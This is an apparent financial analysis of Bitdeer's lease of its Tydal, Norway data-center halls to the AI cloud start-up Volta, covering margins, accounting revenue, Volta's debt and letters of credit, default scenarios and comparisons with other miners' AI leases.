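Discounting future rent makes the lease worth less than the headline total, but it also makes Volta's right to cancel look less serious. At a 10 percent discount rate, the last six years of the 16-year term, which Volta could cancel, are worth about $560 million at the start of the lease, or about a quarter of the term's value. The renewal would add $3.3 billion in payments but less than $500 million to the lease's discounted value.

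These figures show the value of the rent before any costs. The amount the lease adds to the value of Bitdeer's shares also depends on running costs, tax and the money needed to finish the halls.

### What the 90 percent margin counts

Bitdeer expects a net operating income (NOI) margin of about 90 percent. Property companies use NOI to show what a building earns before the costs of owning and financing it. Bitdeer defines the margin as colocation revenue minus direct property operating expenses, property taxes and insurance, divided by colocation revenue. For the first full year, that means $232 million of rent, $23 million of costs and $209 million of NOI.

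NOI differs from the operating income in a company's accounts. It doesn't subtract depreciation, which spreads the cost of a building and its equipment over the years they are used, company overheads, or staff pay in shares. It also excludes interest and income tax, which the accounts subtract after operating income. Bitdeer acknowledges that the excluded costs "have real economic effect" and warns that other companies may calculate NOI differently.

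Property investors use the measure to compare buildings regardless of how much their owners borrowed or spend on head offices. It also excludes depreciation, which is a poor guide to how much cash a building produces, because a well-kept building can last for decades. The measure suits a data center less well than an office block, because cooling and electrical equipment makes up much more of the cost and wears out sooner than walls do.

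Bitdeer's mining business shows how much depreciation can reduce a margin. In the second quarter, the mines it runs with its own machines brought in $168.4 million of revenue. After $84.7 million for electricity and $6.5 million of other direct costs, 46 percent of that revenue was left. A further $79.8 million of costs, mostly depreciation of the machines, turned this into a gross loss of $2.7 million. The halls at Tydal should last far longer than mining machines, so the fall from NOI to profit will be much smaller there. But a margin calculated before depreciation doesn't show whether a project has earned back its cost.

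The treatment of electricity also raises the margin. Bitdeer's contract value includes only base rent and service fees, so reimbursed power appears in neither revenue nor costs. If Bitdeer counted $51 million of power in both, its NOI would still be $209 million, but the margin would fall to 74 percent. If Bitdeer instead had to pay for the power out of the rent, the margin would fall to 68 percent, or to 46 percent if the electricity price doubled. The reimbursement is therefore the main reason Bitdeer can forecast such a steady margin.

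Bitdeer did not reconcile its NOI estimate with operating income under US accounting rules, arguing that this would take "unreasonable effort" because items such as asset write-downs and share awards are hard to predict. Those two items are hard to predict, but depreciation is much easier to forecast once a company knows what a building will cost, and Bitdeer could have given investors a range for it.

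### Contract value and accounting revenue

Bitdeer calls the $4.7 billion "contracted revenue" in the highlights of its release, but says in the notes that the contract figures "do not represent GAAP revenue". GAAP is the set of US accounting rules that Bitdeer adopted in January 2026. The $4.7 billion is the sum of scheduled payments, assuming both sides fully perform the contract, while GAAP determines how much of that money counts as revenue each year.

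For an ordinary lease with fixed increases, those rules generally require a landlord to record the rent in equal yearly amounts. Accountants would first have to decide how long the Tydal lease is likely to last. Bitdeer would record about $293 million a year if they expected Volta to stay for all 16 years, or about $266 million if they counted only the first ten. The service fee may follow separate rules, and reimbursed electricity could add to reported revenue without adding to profit.

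In either case, Bitdeer would report more revenue from the lease in the first year than the $232 million it collects, and less than it collects towards the end. If Bitdeer assumed a 16-year term and Volta left at the end of year 10, Bitdeer would have recorded about $263 million more in revenue than Volta had paid. It would have to write that sum off unless it had revised the assumption in the meantime. Cash received will therefore be a better guide than reported revenue in the first years of the lease.

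### From rent to profit

Bitdeer has published enough about its costs for a rough estimate of what the lease might earn after the items that NOI leaves out, though the estimate needs several assumptions. Michael Potter told analysts that the company had already put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into the site, some of it for mining. If we assume that was $300 million and add the roughly $500 million still to spend, the cost is about $800 million. The first case in the table spreads this cost over 16 years, and the second spreads it over ten, as a cautious owner might if it expected Volta to leave.

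Overheads are harder to assign because one head office serves several businesses. Bitdeer's general and administrative expenses were $34.3 million in the second quarter, or about $137 million a year. Both cases assign 15 percent of that to Tydal, which is roughly the lease's share of revenue if the rest of the company stays at its third-quarter size. The first case uses an assumed loan of $500 million at 7 percent interest. The second uses $1 billion at the same rate because Bitdeer has said it wants to borrow more against Tydal than the site needs.

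| First full year, in millions of dollars | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and service fees | 232 | 232 |
| Direct property costs, property tax and insurance | −23 | −23 |
| **NOI** | **209** | **209** |
| Depreciation | −50 | −80 |
| Share of overheads | −21 | −21 |
| **Operating profit** | **138** | **108** |
| Interest | −35 | −70 |
| **Profit before tax** | **103** | **38** |

The table uses cash rent, so profit under US accounting rules would look higher in the early years. In the first case, the NOI margin of 90 percent becomes an operating margin of 59 percent, and 44 percent of the rent is left before tax. In the second case, the operating margin is 47 percent, and 16 percent of the rent is left before tax. Part of the interest in the second case would be on borrowing for other projects, so a fair judgment of that borrowing would have to include what those projects earned.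 Profit should grow over time because the rent rises every year while depreciation stays level and interest falls as Bitdeer repays the loan.

Even the lower operating margin would be far higher than Bitdeer's current gross margin. According to EconoTimes, the whole company made a gross profit of $10.8 million on third-quarter revenue of $320.7 million, a margin of about 3 percent. In the first case, the lease would earn about $40 million a quarter after depreciation but before overheads, nearly four times that gross profit.

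The lease alone would not make Bitdeer profitable. The company's net loss for the third quarter was $125.5 million. That loss already includes the overheads in the table, so in the first case the lease would improve the quarterly result by about $31 million before tax, a quarter of the loss.

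## Volta, its customer and the bank guarantees behind the rent

Every estimate of Bitdeer's profit at Tydal assumes that Volta pays its rent, and Volta will depend on a single customer, an AI lab, for the money. Volta has to use the lab's payments to cover rent and electricity from Bitdeer's subsidiary, interest and principal for the investors who financed its chips, and wages for its own staff. NVIDIA and Dell should get most of their money near the start, when Volta buys the equipment. Dell will probably build the servers and cabinets around NVIDIA's chips.

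Bitdeer has announced no direct contract with the lab. If Volta failed while the lab was still paying, Bitdeer could not simply bill the lab for the rent. If the lab stopped paying, Volta would lose its income from the site and still owe about $20 million a month in rent.

### A company founded in January

Ricard Boada set up Volta in January 2026 with £1 of share capital, according to company filings examined in *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic* (Young, 2026). Boada, then 33, had been a senior vice-president in the infrastructure group of Brookfield, a large Canadian investment manager, where he worked on AI deals including a $5 billion partnership with Bloom Energy. His co-founder, Sofia Gumuzio, also came from Brookfield. By August Volta had about 100 staff in London, Palo Alto and New York.

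Volta (2026) introduced itself publicly on August 4, the day Bitdeer published the lease terms. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $10 billion deal with AI cloud startup Volta* that the company had raised about $300 million in its first two funding rounds, at a valuation of $2.4 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and NVIDIA led the latest round. The technology investor Altimeter, the Spanish investment firm Azora and the family office of Dell founder Michael Dell also invested.

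Volta rents out GPUs, like CoreWeave and Nscale. Boada argues that computing has become a kind of infrastructure and that companies should finance it like power stations or toll roads, with large loans backed by long contracts. Volta claims that handling every step itself will speed up construction and make borrowing cheaper.

Tydal is Volta's first project, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, called the company "barely old enough to have a logo". When Young asked about the status of its projects, Volta declined to answer and pointed to a wider pipeline in North America and Europe. It may not file accounts until the end of September 2027, by which time it should have been paying rent for nine months. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta*, the company says it has secured a gigawatt of power,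 more than seven times what it is renting at Tydal. Other sites could give Volta income that does not depend on one customer, but for the next few years they are more likely to compete with Tydal for cash and engineers.

The investors usually cited in Volta's favor are weaker evidence than they seem that it can pay its rent for ten years. NVIDIA will sell Volta chips worth far more than the $300 million that Volta raised from all its investors, and Dell will sell it equipment too. Either company could therefore profit from its investment through sales alone, even if the shares became worthless. The investors do bring useful experience, especially if the installation runs into trouble. Two of Volta's directors, Shangda Xu and Raghu Raghuram, come from Andreessen Horowitz, and NVIDIA and Dell know better than almost anyone how to get thousands of GPUs working.

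### The customer nobody has named officially

Neither Volta nor Bitdeer has named the lab. The name comes from Bloomberg, which reported on August 4 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter who asked not to be named because the deal was not public, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra*. Neither Anthropic nor Volta had confirmed the name when WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) appeared a day later.

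Many later articles state the customer's name as fact, but most rely on Bloomberg's report and add no confirmation. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) may be an exception. It is an exclusive about Volta's borrowing and describes Tydal as an Anthropic-backed project. Anyone marketing a loan against the contract would have had to tell lenders who the customer was, so Bloomberg's report is probably right, though it remains unconfirmed.

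The size of the contract is more certain, because Volta itself announced the $10 billion figure. That averages $1.67 billion a year over six years, about seven times the first year's rent. Volta plans to install about 36,000 GPUs, so the lab would pay roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour if the contract covers every chip around the clock. It is not public whether the lab has to pay for capacity it leaves idle. Contracts that require this, known as take-or-pay, are common when a lender finances the chips.

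If the customer is Anthropic, it can afford the payments to Volta, which would take about 2.5 percent of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic也要付10%高息，AI债市怎么了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, and the company said it had made an adjusted profit for two quarters in a row.

The same figures show that Anthropic would depend little on Tydal. It also buys computing from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, among others, and its agreement with Amazon alone covers up to five gigawatts, about 40 times the capacity at Tydal. A customer with so many suppliers is likely to honor a six-year contract but has no particular need to renew it.

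### Volta's $5 billion loan

Two $5 billion financings have been reported for Volta, and it is unclear whether they are separate. Volta's launch announcement in August included a $5 billion program that Azora had set up to pay for Volta's future sites. That day, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation* that Volta had "lined up" the money. Three weeks later, JPMorgan was sounding out lenders about a $5 billion package for Volta. In *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that nobody had explained whether JPMorgan was finding lenders for Azora's program or raising a second sum.

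JPMorgan's package went to market in October, with Goldman Sachs as the other lead bank. The Chinese financial journalist 李, citing the loan market tracker PitchBook LCD, described a six-year, $5.012 billion package in *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*. A $3.712 billion loan would buy the GPUs, and a $1.3 billion loan would provide cash collateral for the letters of credit behind the Tydal lease.

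Those two amounts are specific to Tydal, while Azora's program is for several sites, so the program is more likely separate from JPMorgan's financing. If it is, the loan that closed is JPMorgan's, and Volta has not yet announced any borrowing from the program.

The two banks underwrote only the $1.3 billion, promising to provide it themselves if investors did not. They offered the $3.7 billion chip loan on a "best efforts" basis, so they would not have had to fund any part they failed to sell. This difference makes sense because the $1.3 billion stays in an account unless Volta defaults on its rent, while the $3.7 billion pays for chips that lose value every year.

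Investors did lend to Volta, but on expensive terms. The banks first offered the loans at 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar borrowing, and at 97 to 98 cents per dollar of debt. 财联社, citing Bloomberg, reported that the banks completed the deal on October 15 at 6.5 points and 95 cents. Volta would also owe a penalty for repaying early. The yields the banks first advertised imply a benchmark rate of about 4.5 percent. On that basis, Volta pays about 11 percent interest, and the discount raises the lenders' return to roughly 12 percent.

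If Volta draws the full amount, it will owe $5.01 billion but receive about $250 million less because of the discount. That difference is nearly as much as all the share capital Volta had raised by August.

CoreWeave, a much larger AI cloud company that has borrowed heavily against GPUs, is the natural comparison. The table's figures come from *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (李, The Energy Mag, 2026) and *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

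| Borrower and loan | Date in 2026 | Percentage points above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion, investment-grade rating | March | 2.25 |
| CoreWeave, $3.1 billion | May | 4.5 |
| CoreWeave, $2.6 billion | August | 5.5 |
| Volta, $5.0 billion, no rating | October | 6.5 |
| CoreWeave, $4.3 billion, against a contract with Meta | November, still on offer | 3.25 |

Volta's interest rate was high partly because lenders were wary of the whole data center sector. Goldman Sachs found that the average high-yield data center bond had fallen from 101 cents on the dollar in June to about 95 in October. DiMauro and Hoffman saw signs of this nervousness in the high interest rates and in a provision about credit ratings. But Volta still paid a percentage point more than CoreWeave had paid in August on a loan that Bloomberg also partly linked to capacity for Anthropic. Some of that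 difference must be due to Volta's short record. Volta's first big loan does not support the claim that its model makes borrowing cheaper.

### What is left of the $10 billion

The table gives a rough budget for the six-year contract based on these terms, assuming that the lab pays evenly, the benchmark stays at 4.5 percent, and Volta repays the chip loan in equal yearly installments over six years. The $1.3 billion in the collateral account is assumed to earn the benchmark rate, so the account's net cost to Volta is only the 6.5 percentage points it pays above that rate. Electricity is budgeted at Bitdeer's average price.

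| Volta at Tydal over six years | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Payments from the AI lab | 10.0 |
| Interest and principal on the chip loan | −5.3 |
| Rent and service fees to Bitdeer | −1.5 |
| Net cost of the cash behind the letters of credit | −0.5 |
| Electricity | −0.3 |
| **Left for staff, other equipment, overheads, tax and profit** | **2.4** |

On these assumptions, Volta can pay its rent comfortably as long as the lab pays Volta. Rent would take only 15 percent of Volta's income, and the company would have about $400 million a year left before its other costs. Because chips earn nothing without a powered building, the loan agreement probably lets Volta pay the rent before its debts, as such agreements usually do.

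The guarantee, which benefits Bitdeer, costs Volta about $85 million a year, or 6.5 percent of $1.3 billion. That adds more than a third to the first year's rent.

Volta's budget is most at risk at the start. Once Volta has drawn the full chip loan, it owes about $34 million a month in interest, whether or not the halls are open. A three-month delay to the whole project would therefore cost it about $100 million in interest before it had earned anything. Delays by Bitdeer's builders could weaken Volta's finances, and Bitdeer relies on Volta to pay the rent.

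### How a letter of credit works

The tenant asks a bank for a letter of credit, the bank issues it, and the landlord, as the beneficiary, is the only one who can draw on it. Landlords use standby letters, which all three parties hope will never be drawn on.

To draw on the letter, the landlord sends the bank the documents it lists, often just a signed statement that the tenant has defaulted and owes a certain sum. If the documents match the letter's wording, the bank has to pay, normally within days, without investigating who is right. A tenant that believes it owed nothing has to argue with the landlord after the bank has paid. The bank's promise also survives the tenant's bankruptcy, because the bank pays from its own funds. A guarantee from Volta's parent company would be much weaker, since the parent would probably be in trouble at the same time as Volta.

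How well a bank guarantee protects the landlord depends on its terms. Some guarantees let the landlord claim only overdue rent, so the money arrives month by month, while others let it draw the full amount after a serious default. In many, the guaranteed amount falls on a schedule as the tenant builds a payment record. Most run for a year at a time and renew automatically unless the bank gives notice, so a careful landlord insists on the right to draw the full amount if it does and no replacement arrives. When two banks take part, each is normally liable only for its own share.

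### The letters behind the Tydal lease

In its August release, Bitdeer (2026) named affiliates of JPMorgan and "another top-tier global financial institution" as the intended arrangers of its own letters. The second institution is probably Goldman Sachs, given its role in the October loan. The wording does not make clear whether the arrangers would also issue the letters. Bitdeer disclosed that the letters total $1.3 billion and that it can end the lease if Volta misses the milestones for providing them. It has not published those milestones, the conditions for drawing on the letters, their expiry dates or any schedule for reducing the amount.

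Bitdeer calls the arrangement "institutional-grade", which is fair from its side. If the banks' letters guaranteeing the rent are in place, Bitdeer can rely on major banks instead of a company with no published accounts. The letters are not evidence that the banks have confidence in Volta, because Volta covers them in full by pledging $1.3 billion in cash that it borrows from investors. If Bitdeer draws on the letters, the banks pay it and take the cash, and Volta then owes the investors money that it probably does not have. The investors therefore carry the risk of a default, and they are charging about 12 percent for it.

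财联社 instead describes the $1.3 billion as money to pay data center fees. That is compatible with PitchBook's account if it means fees that Volta fails to pay. PitchBook's account is more precise, and the amount it gives equals the total that Bitdeer had announced two months earlier.

The banks have probably issued the letters, although neither they nor Bitdeer has announced it, and Bitdeer could easily do so. Volta did not have the cash to back the letters in August, but it has had nearly all of it since October 15, from a $1.3 billion loan. At 95 cents on the dollar, the loan yields only $1.235 billion, so Volta would have to find the other $65 million elsewhere if the banks want full cover. Issuing a letter against cash takes a bank days rather than months, and Bitdeer was still promoting the lease in its November results, nearly four weeks after the loan closed.

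### Six years of income and ten years of rent

The lab's contract runs for six years, while Volta is committed to Bitdeer for ten. Stanciuc called this gap "the question any lender will ask first". If the six years start when the halls open, the lab can leave between the end of 2032 and March 2033, almost four years before Volta can.

Under the rent formula, Volta will pay Bitdeer about $1.5 billion in the first six years, when the lab's payments to Volta will be several times the rent. Volta will owe another $1.16 billion for years seven to ten, for which it has no customer under contract yet. The letters of credit total $1.3 billion, about $140 million more than the rent for those four years. The parties may well have chosen that amount to cover this later rent, although Bitdeer has not explained the figure.

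Such mismatches are common in the industry. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, described one at CoreWeave, where the customer contracts behind the August loan average about three years and the loan lasts about five. CoreWeave's lenders have to trust that it will find new customers when those contracts end. Volta's lenders avoided that problem by lending for six years, the length of the lab's contract. Volta bears the risk for the lease years that the contract doesn't cover. If Volta cannot pay, that risk passes to Bitdeer and the bank guarantees behind the rent.

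### If Volta defaults in year two

If Volta paid for the first year and then stopped, it would still owe about $2.43 billion for years two to ten. If Bitdeer could draw the full $1.3 billion in bank guarantees, it would cover the rent until just after the end of year six, leaving $1.13 billion uncovered.

However, Bitdeer would not leave the halls empty for nine years. If it took 18 months to find a tenant and the new rent was 30 percent lower, the shortfall through year ten would be about $980 million, which the letters would cover. If the new rent was half of Volta's, the shortfall would be about $1.4 billion, slightly more than the letters would cover. Bitdeer would also have recovered its investment, since one year of rent plus the letters comes to $1.53 billion and the site may have cost roughly $800 million.

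A default so early is unlikely to go that far if the lab is still paying. Volta's lenders would be owed about $3.2 billion, and the chips securing that debt would be in Bitdeer's halls. The lenders could keep the chips earning revenue by paying the rent of $20 million a month, or by finding another operator to take over both the lease and the customer. Bitdeer would be worse off if the lab had failed or demand for computing had collapsed, because the lenders would have less reason to step in and Bitdeer would be looking for a tenant while other landlords were too. The letters would then matter a great deal, as would the wording that determines whether Bitdeer can draw the full amount at once.

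### If no customer replaces the lab after year six

Even without a crisis, Volta could be left with 36,000 old GPUs and $277 million in rent for year seven. This would happen if the lab used the site for six years, paid every bill and then moved to newer chips elsewhere.

If Volta had repaid the chip loan by 2033, it would have to cover about $330 million a year in rent and electricity. With every chip in use, that comes to about $1.04 per GPU-hour, 80 percent less than the lab is paying now. With only 70 percent in use, Volta would have to charge nearer $1.50, plus the cost of repairs and staff. Whether anyone will pay that for a six-year-old chip depends on how quickly newer ones improve and how scarce powered buildings still are. If nobody will, Volta could replace the chips, but it would need another loan, and probably another customer to secure that loan.

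Volta might also decide to let its Norwegian subsidiary default. The letters would then cover all the rent for years seven to ten, provided they were still worth $1.3 billion. If they had shrunk in line with the committed rent, they would be worth about $570 million, or two years' rent.

The loan that funds the collateral for the letters also falls due at a bad time for Volta. A six-year loan from October 2026 has to be repaid in October 2032, a few months before the lab's contract ends. Volta would have to refinance $1.3 billion when it had the least income to show a new lender. If it failed, the banks would lose their collateral and would presumably refuse to renew the letters.

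Bitdeer has not published the terms that would determine what happens if a bank declines to renew. If the letters let Bitdeer draw the full amount in that case, it could collect $1.3 billion before the old loan was repaid and hold the money as security for the remaining rent. If they don't, the guarantee could expire just before the four years it seems designed to cover.

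## How the terms compare with other bitcoin miners' AI leases

Bitdeer entered the AI leasing business about a year after several American rivals. In August 2025 TeraWulf (2025) announced that Fluidstack would lease more than 360 megawatts of computing capacity at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's site in western New York. Fluidstack, which Weiss (2025) described in Fortune as a British AI computing start-up, is the tenant there, as Volta is at Tydal. A month later Cipher Mining (2025) also leased its Barber Lake site in Texas to Fluidstack. In May 2026 Hut 8 (2026) leased the first part of Beacon Point, a one-gigawatt campus in Texas, to a more creditworthy tenant. Hut 8 identifies it only as a "high-investment-grade" company, meaning that rating agencies consider it very unlikely to default.

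### Rents by one measure

These contracts last from 10 to 25 years, so their total values are a poor measure of price. The table divides each value by the IT kilowatts and by the months in the firm term, the period before the tenant can leave. Tydal's firm term is ten years and worth $2.66 billion, or $183 per kilowatt per month, compared with an average of $202 over the full 16 years.

Average annual rent still makes long leases look more lucrative, because rent rises every year. The last column therefore estimates first-year rent, assuming that rent rises by 3 percent annually under every contract, as it does at Tydal and Beacon Point. This assumption also fits Barber Lake, where Cipher valued the lease at $3 billion over ten years and $7 billion over twenty, which implies an annual rise of about 2.9 percent.

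The table also includes TeraWulf's Abernathy joint venture (TeraWulf, 2025), the 39 megawatts that Cipher Mining (2025) added at Barber Lake, and Hut 8's River Bend, whose terms appear in EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026). The two most recent competing leases are for Justified in Kentucky, which TeraWulf (2026) leased directly to Anthropic, and the Dallas developer Applied Digital's contract, which Faisal (2026) covered in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*.

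| Lease | Announced | IT megawatts | Firm term, years | Value over firm term | Average monthly rent per kilowatt | Estimated first-year rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, TeraWulf | Aug. 2025 | 360 | 10 | $6.7 billion | $155 | $135 |
| Barber Lake, Cipher | Sept. 2025 | 168 | 10 | $3.0 billion | $149 | $130 |
| Abernathy, TeraWulf | Oct. 2025 | 168 | 25 | $9.5 billion | $188 | $129 |
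| Barber Lake addition, Cipher | Nov. 2025 | 39 | 10 | $0.83 billion | $177 | $155 |
| River Bend, Hut 8 | Dec. 2025 | 245 | 15 | $7.0 billion | $159 | $128 |
| Beacon Point, first lease, Hut 8 | May 2026 | 352 | 15 | $9.8 billion | $155 | $125 |
| **Tydal, Bitdeer** | **Aug. 2026** | **121** | **10** | **$2.66 billion** | **$183** | **$160** |
| Justified, TeraWulf | Aug. 2026 | 401 | 20 | $19 billion | $197 | $147 |
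| Applied Digital | Nov. 2026 | 150 | 18 | $5.4 billion | $167 | $128 |

Six of the nine contracts have starting rents between $125 and $135. Tydal's is the highest, at $160. The estimates for the longest leases depend heavily on the assumed annual increase. For example, if Abernathy's rent rises by only 2 percent a year, its starting rent is $147.

NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) provides a comparison with rent already billed. Core Scientific, another miner turned landlord, had $215.4 million of colocation revenue in the third quarter of 2026 while billing 485 megawatts, or $148 per kilowatt per month. The true rate may be higher, since revenue grew nearly 60 percent in one quarter and Core Scientific probably did not bill all 485 megawatts throughout. It may also be lower, since the revenue may include electricity that customers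 reimburse.

Contracts that include chips are not directly comparable with leases for space and power alone. IREN, also a bitcoin miner, earned $200 million from its AI cloud in one quarter, according to NewsBTC's *IREN's Bitcoin Mining Revenue Falls as AI Cloud Sales Nearly Triple* (2026), but its customers pay for GPUs as well as space and power. Volta's contract with the AI lab, which includes chips, is worth $10 billion over six years, or about $1,150 per kilowatt per month, while Volta rents the same halls for $160 per kilowatt per month.

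### What the landlord keeps

The landlords pay different expenses out of these rents. Beacon Point is a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays operating expenses, taxes and insurance on top of the rent, according to The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease*. When Hut 8 (2026) announced a second Beacon Point lease on nearly the same terms in July, it expected all $9.8 billion of the contract value to become net operating income. Bitdeer expects 90 percent at Tydal, and Cipher expected 80 to 85 percent at Barber Lake.

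After those costs, Bitdeer's Tydal starts at about $144 per kilowatt, Hut 8's Beacon Point at $125 and Cipher's Barber Lake at $104 to $110. Bitdeer's advantage over Hut 8 shrinks to about 15 percent, while its advantage over Cipher grows to about a third.

Cipher almost certainly passes its electricity costs on to its tenant too, so they do not explain the gap. At Bitdeer's average power price, electricity for Barber Lake at its maximum of 244 gross megawatts would cost about $94 million a year. That is nearly a third of the average rent, so Cipher could not keep 80 percent of the rent if it paid for the electricity itself.

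### Why Volta pays more

Bitdeer promised to deliver the first half of Volta's halls less than five months after publishing the terms. TeraWulf expects to start delivering Justified in the second half of 2027, and Applied Digital expects to start delivering its 150 megawatts in the first half of 2028. An AI cloud company that can open a year before its competitors can afford much higher rent.

Hut 8's latest contract suggests that other tenants also pay for speed. On December 1 Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease to an unnamed developer of frontier AI models. The site will use about 200 megawatts of utility capacity that is already energized, and Hut 8 aims to finish it in the second quarter of 2027. The first-year rent is about $128 per kilowatt of utility capacity, compared with $88 at Beacon Point. The rent per IT kilowatt depends on the site's design, which we have to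 guess. It would start at about $141 with Tydal's ratio of gross to IT power and about $182 with Beacon Point's. This is also a triple-net lease, so Hut 8 may well be getting a better price than Bitdeer got four months earlier.

Norway's cold climate slightly lowers a tenant's power bill. Barber Lake has up to 1.45 gross megawatts for every IT megawatt, and Tydal has 1.1. If both sites drew their maximum all year, the difference would cost a tenant about $11 per kilowatt per month at Bitdeer's average power price. The real saving should be smaller, because a Texas site like Barber Lake needs its full cooling capacity only on the hottest days.

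Some of the premium probably also reflects Volta's short history, since Bitdeer could reasonably charge a company founded in January more than Hut 8 could charge one with a high credit rating.

Bitdeer will earn the premium for speed only if it finishes on time, and its rivals' schedules have slipped. In August 2025, TeraWulf expected CB-5, a building at Lake Mariner, to begin operating in the second half of 2026, but a year later the target was early 2027. TeraWulf has other halls in use and earned $63 million from AI leases in the third quarter of 2026 (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*), while Bitdeer has yet to collect any rent at Tydal.

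### Construction costs

Bitdeer's announcement gives a construction cost of about $4.0 million per IT megawatt, counting only what the company still had to spend as of August. Cipher estimated $9 million to $11 million per megawatt for Barber Lake, and TeraWulf's guidance for Lake Mariner is $8 million to $10 million, but those figures cover whole projects. If $300 million of Bitdeer's earlier spending was also for Volta's halls, its cost is about $6.6 million per megawatt.

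That would still be cheap. Bitdeer already had a substation, a grid connection and buildings on the site, though Cipher and TeraWulf were also building at sites that already had power. On an $800 million total, Tydal's first-year NOI of $209 million is a return of 26 percent before overheads, tax and interest. The same calculation for Barber Lake, using the middle of Cipher's ranges, gives about 13 percent. Bitdeer's return would be that low only if it had spent about $1.1 billion before August, and its chief financial officer spoke of hundreds of millions. The high return on construction spending is the best feature of the Tydal deal, and it comes more from the low cost of the halls than from the high rent.

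Building costs have risen across the industry since Cipher made its estimate. Cipher's chief executive, Tyler Page, said in November 2026 that the company now settles the design before it signs a lease, according to 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). A landlord that fixes the rent first has to pay for any later increase in construction costs. Bitdeer was less exposed to such increases than most, since it had hired its contractor three months before signing and planned to open the first halls within the year.

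### A guarantee in exchange for warrants

Cipher and TeraWulf, like Bitdeer, each had a young tenant whose promise to pay would not satisfy a lender. Google agreed to pay part of the rent owed by their tenant, Fluidstack, if Fluidstack failed to, so banks and bond investors could lend against Google's credit for that part. In return, the landlords gave Google warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price. If Google uses them, the number of shares grows and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

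Cipher gave Google warrants for about 24 million shares, or 5.4 percent of the enlarged company, in return for $1.4 billion of support. TeraWulf first gave Google warrants for 8 percent of its shares in return for a $1.8 billion guarantee, according to a summary of *TeraWulf, Inc. Q2 FY2025 Earnings Call*. When Fluidstack leased more space days later, Google guaranteed another $1.4 billion, and its potential stake in TeraWulf rose to about 14 percent.

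| | Tydal | Beacon Point, first lease | Lake Mariner | Barber Lake, 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Volta, an AI cloud start-up | Unnamed company with a high credit rating | Fluidstack, an AI cloud start-up | Fluidstack |
| Who pays for power | Tenant | Tenant | Probably tenant | Probably tenant |
| Construction cost per IT megawatt | $4.0 million remaining, perhaps $6.6 million in all | No figure in Hut 8's July release | $8–10 million | $9–11 million |
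| Credit support | $1.3 billion in bank letters of credit | Tenant's own credit | $3.2 billion from Google | $1.4 billion from Google |
| Equity given for support | None | None announced | Warrants, for a stake of about 14 percent | Warrants, for a stake of about 5.4 percent |

The credit support at Tydal covers a typical share of the rent. Google's guarantees equal 47 percent of the ten-year rent at Barber Lake and 48 percent at Lake Mariner, and Volta's letters of credit equal 49 percent of the rent for its ten firm years. In each case, the support would pay the rent for about five years from the opening.

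A bank takes almost no risk on the tenant because Volta's cash covers the bank. Google accepts the risk that Fluidstack fails, and puts up cash only if that happens. A bank also has no use for an empty data center, whereas Google buys and sells computing on a vast scale, so it could use the halls itself or find a customer for them. That makes Google a more useful guarantor for the landlord in a long default, though a bank's letter is probably the quicker way to get money.

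Neither form of support necessarily protects the landlord during construction. TeraWulf had to deliver CB-3, another Lake Mariner building, in July 2026 before $600 million of Google's support took effect. Bitdeer could end the lease if the letters never arrived, but it would already have built halls for Volta.

### What Bitdeer saved by issuing no warrants

Bitdeer listed among the deal's highlights that it had issued no shares or warrants "as part of this transaction" and that its affiliates kept full ownership of the campus. If it had given up equity at the same rates as Cipher and TeraWulf, $1.3 billion of support would have required between 5 and 6 percent of the company. Guarantors presumably care more about dollars than percentages, so the percentage could have been higher or lower depending on Bitdeer's market value.

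TeraWulf's accounts show how much such a promise can cost. Its warrant liabilities, which should be mostly Google's, rose from $845 million at the end of 2025 to $1.82 billion in June 2026 because its shares had gone up. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reported that they produced a paper gain of about $728 million in the next quarter. Reiner's *Cipher Q3 Profit Rests on $127M Google Warrant Gain* (2026) reported a similar gain of $127.2 million at Cipher that quarter. These gains and losses involve no cash, but Google can claim actual shares. Scaled down to $1.3 billion of support, TeraWulf's two liability figures would be about $340 million and $740 million. Warrants cost the most when the company does well, which is some comfort to its shareholders but also means that they cannot know the cost in advance.

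At Tydal, Volta pays for the support instead. The cash behind the letters of credit costs it about $85 million a year, or $59 per kilowatt per month. Adding the rent brings Volta's first-year total to $219 per kilowatt per month before electricity, over 60 percent more than Fluidstack's opening rent at Lake Mariner or Barber Lake. Bitdeer is therefore charging a higher rent and has also shifted to its tenant a cost that Cipher's and TeraWulf's shareholders bore.

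In return, Volta may have received the right to leave after ten years, though neither company has described such a trade. If Volta left and Bitdeer needed 18 months to find a tenant at 30 percent less rent, Bitdeer would lose about $280 million, discounted at 10 percent a year to the start of the lease. If the chance of that is one in three, the right costs Bitdeer less than $100 million, well below even the lower estimate for the warrants. Early delivery more likely explains why Volta was willing to pay so much.

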